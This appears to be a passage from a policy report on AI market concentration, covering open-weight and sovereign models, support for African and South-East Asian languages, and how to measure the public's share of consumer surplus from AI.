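A large market such as the European Union can set conditions. Gahntz recommends making it easier to leave a cloud company, requiring products to work together, buying from alternative suppliers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. He thinks these measures would help in almost any future market. He thinks Europe would be strongest if the best models are specialised, because its industrial companies have data that developers of general models lack. A small country can follow some of his advice on public purchasing, but it has little power to make Amazon or Google change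 their terms.

Poorer countries with many potential customers can still benefit from rivalry between AI companies. In late 2025 OpenAI gave Indians a free year of its cheaper subscription, and Google gave customers of the phone company Jio 18 free months of its own subscription. The companies presumably hope to charge those users later. They have less reason to make such offers in a country of 5 million people.

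Some governments have paid for models of their own. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. It was well behind the best models, but its makers also published its training data and methods, so others can check and rebuild it. Singapore's national AI programme trained its first SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages from scratch, then began adapting open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This saved most of the cost of training and let the programme switch to a better base model whenever one appeared.

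Open-weight models help countries that have skilled engineers and some computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within about a year. Low prices also help people who don't download models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. DeepSeek's app is free, and Chinese developers generally earn little from AI. The six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth as much from it as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

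But open models don't help everyone equally. *IrokoBench* (Adelani and colleagues, 2024) tested models in African languages and found that the best open one achieved only 63% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A country whose languages the open models handle badly has to collect its own text and recordings before it can do what Singapore did. It also depends on foreign companies to keep publishing new weights.

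### Measuring the public's share

The public's share of the gains is consumer surplus divided by the sum of consumer surplus and profits along the whole supply chain. The share can fall while the public becomes better off. If consumer surplus rose from $183 billion to $250 billion while profits rose from $100 billion to $300 billion, the public would gain $67 billion, but its share would drop from 65% to 45%. Researchers should report both the surplus and the share, because a policy could raise the public's share while leaving both the public and the companies with less.

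To find out how concentration affects either number, researchers would need to compare markets with more and fewer suppliers. They could ask people how much money they would accept to give up one company's AI while keeping the rest. A small sum would mean people have good alternatives. The 19 days without Fable 5 were an accidental version of this experiment. Sales records from those days could show where Anthropic's customers went, what they paid, and whether competitors raised prices or reduced discounts.

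Other evidence would have to come from businesses, since list prices don't show what a bank or an airline pays under a private contract. If a law firm halves its costs with AI, its clients benefit only if its fees fall too. Chip buyers could report what Nvidia charges them before and after a comparable chip becomes available. To show how well AI serves speakers of smaller languages, developers could publish the accuracy and cost of the same task in each language they sell in. If the gaps between languages narrowed faster where local companies could get chips and open models cheaply, concentration would be part of the cause. If the gaps stayed the same, the remedy would more likely be public money for text, recordings and people who speak the language.
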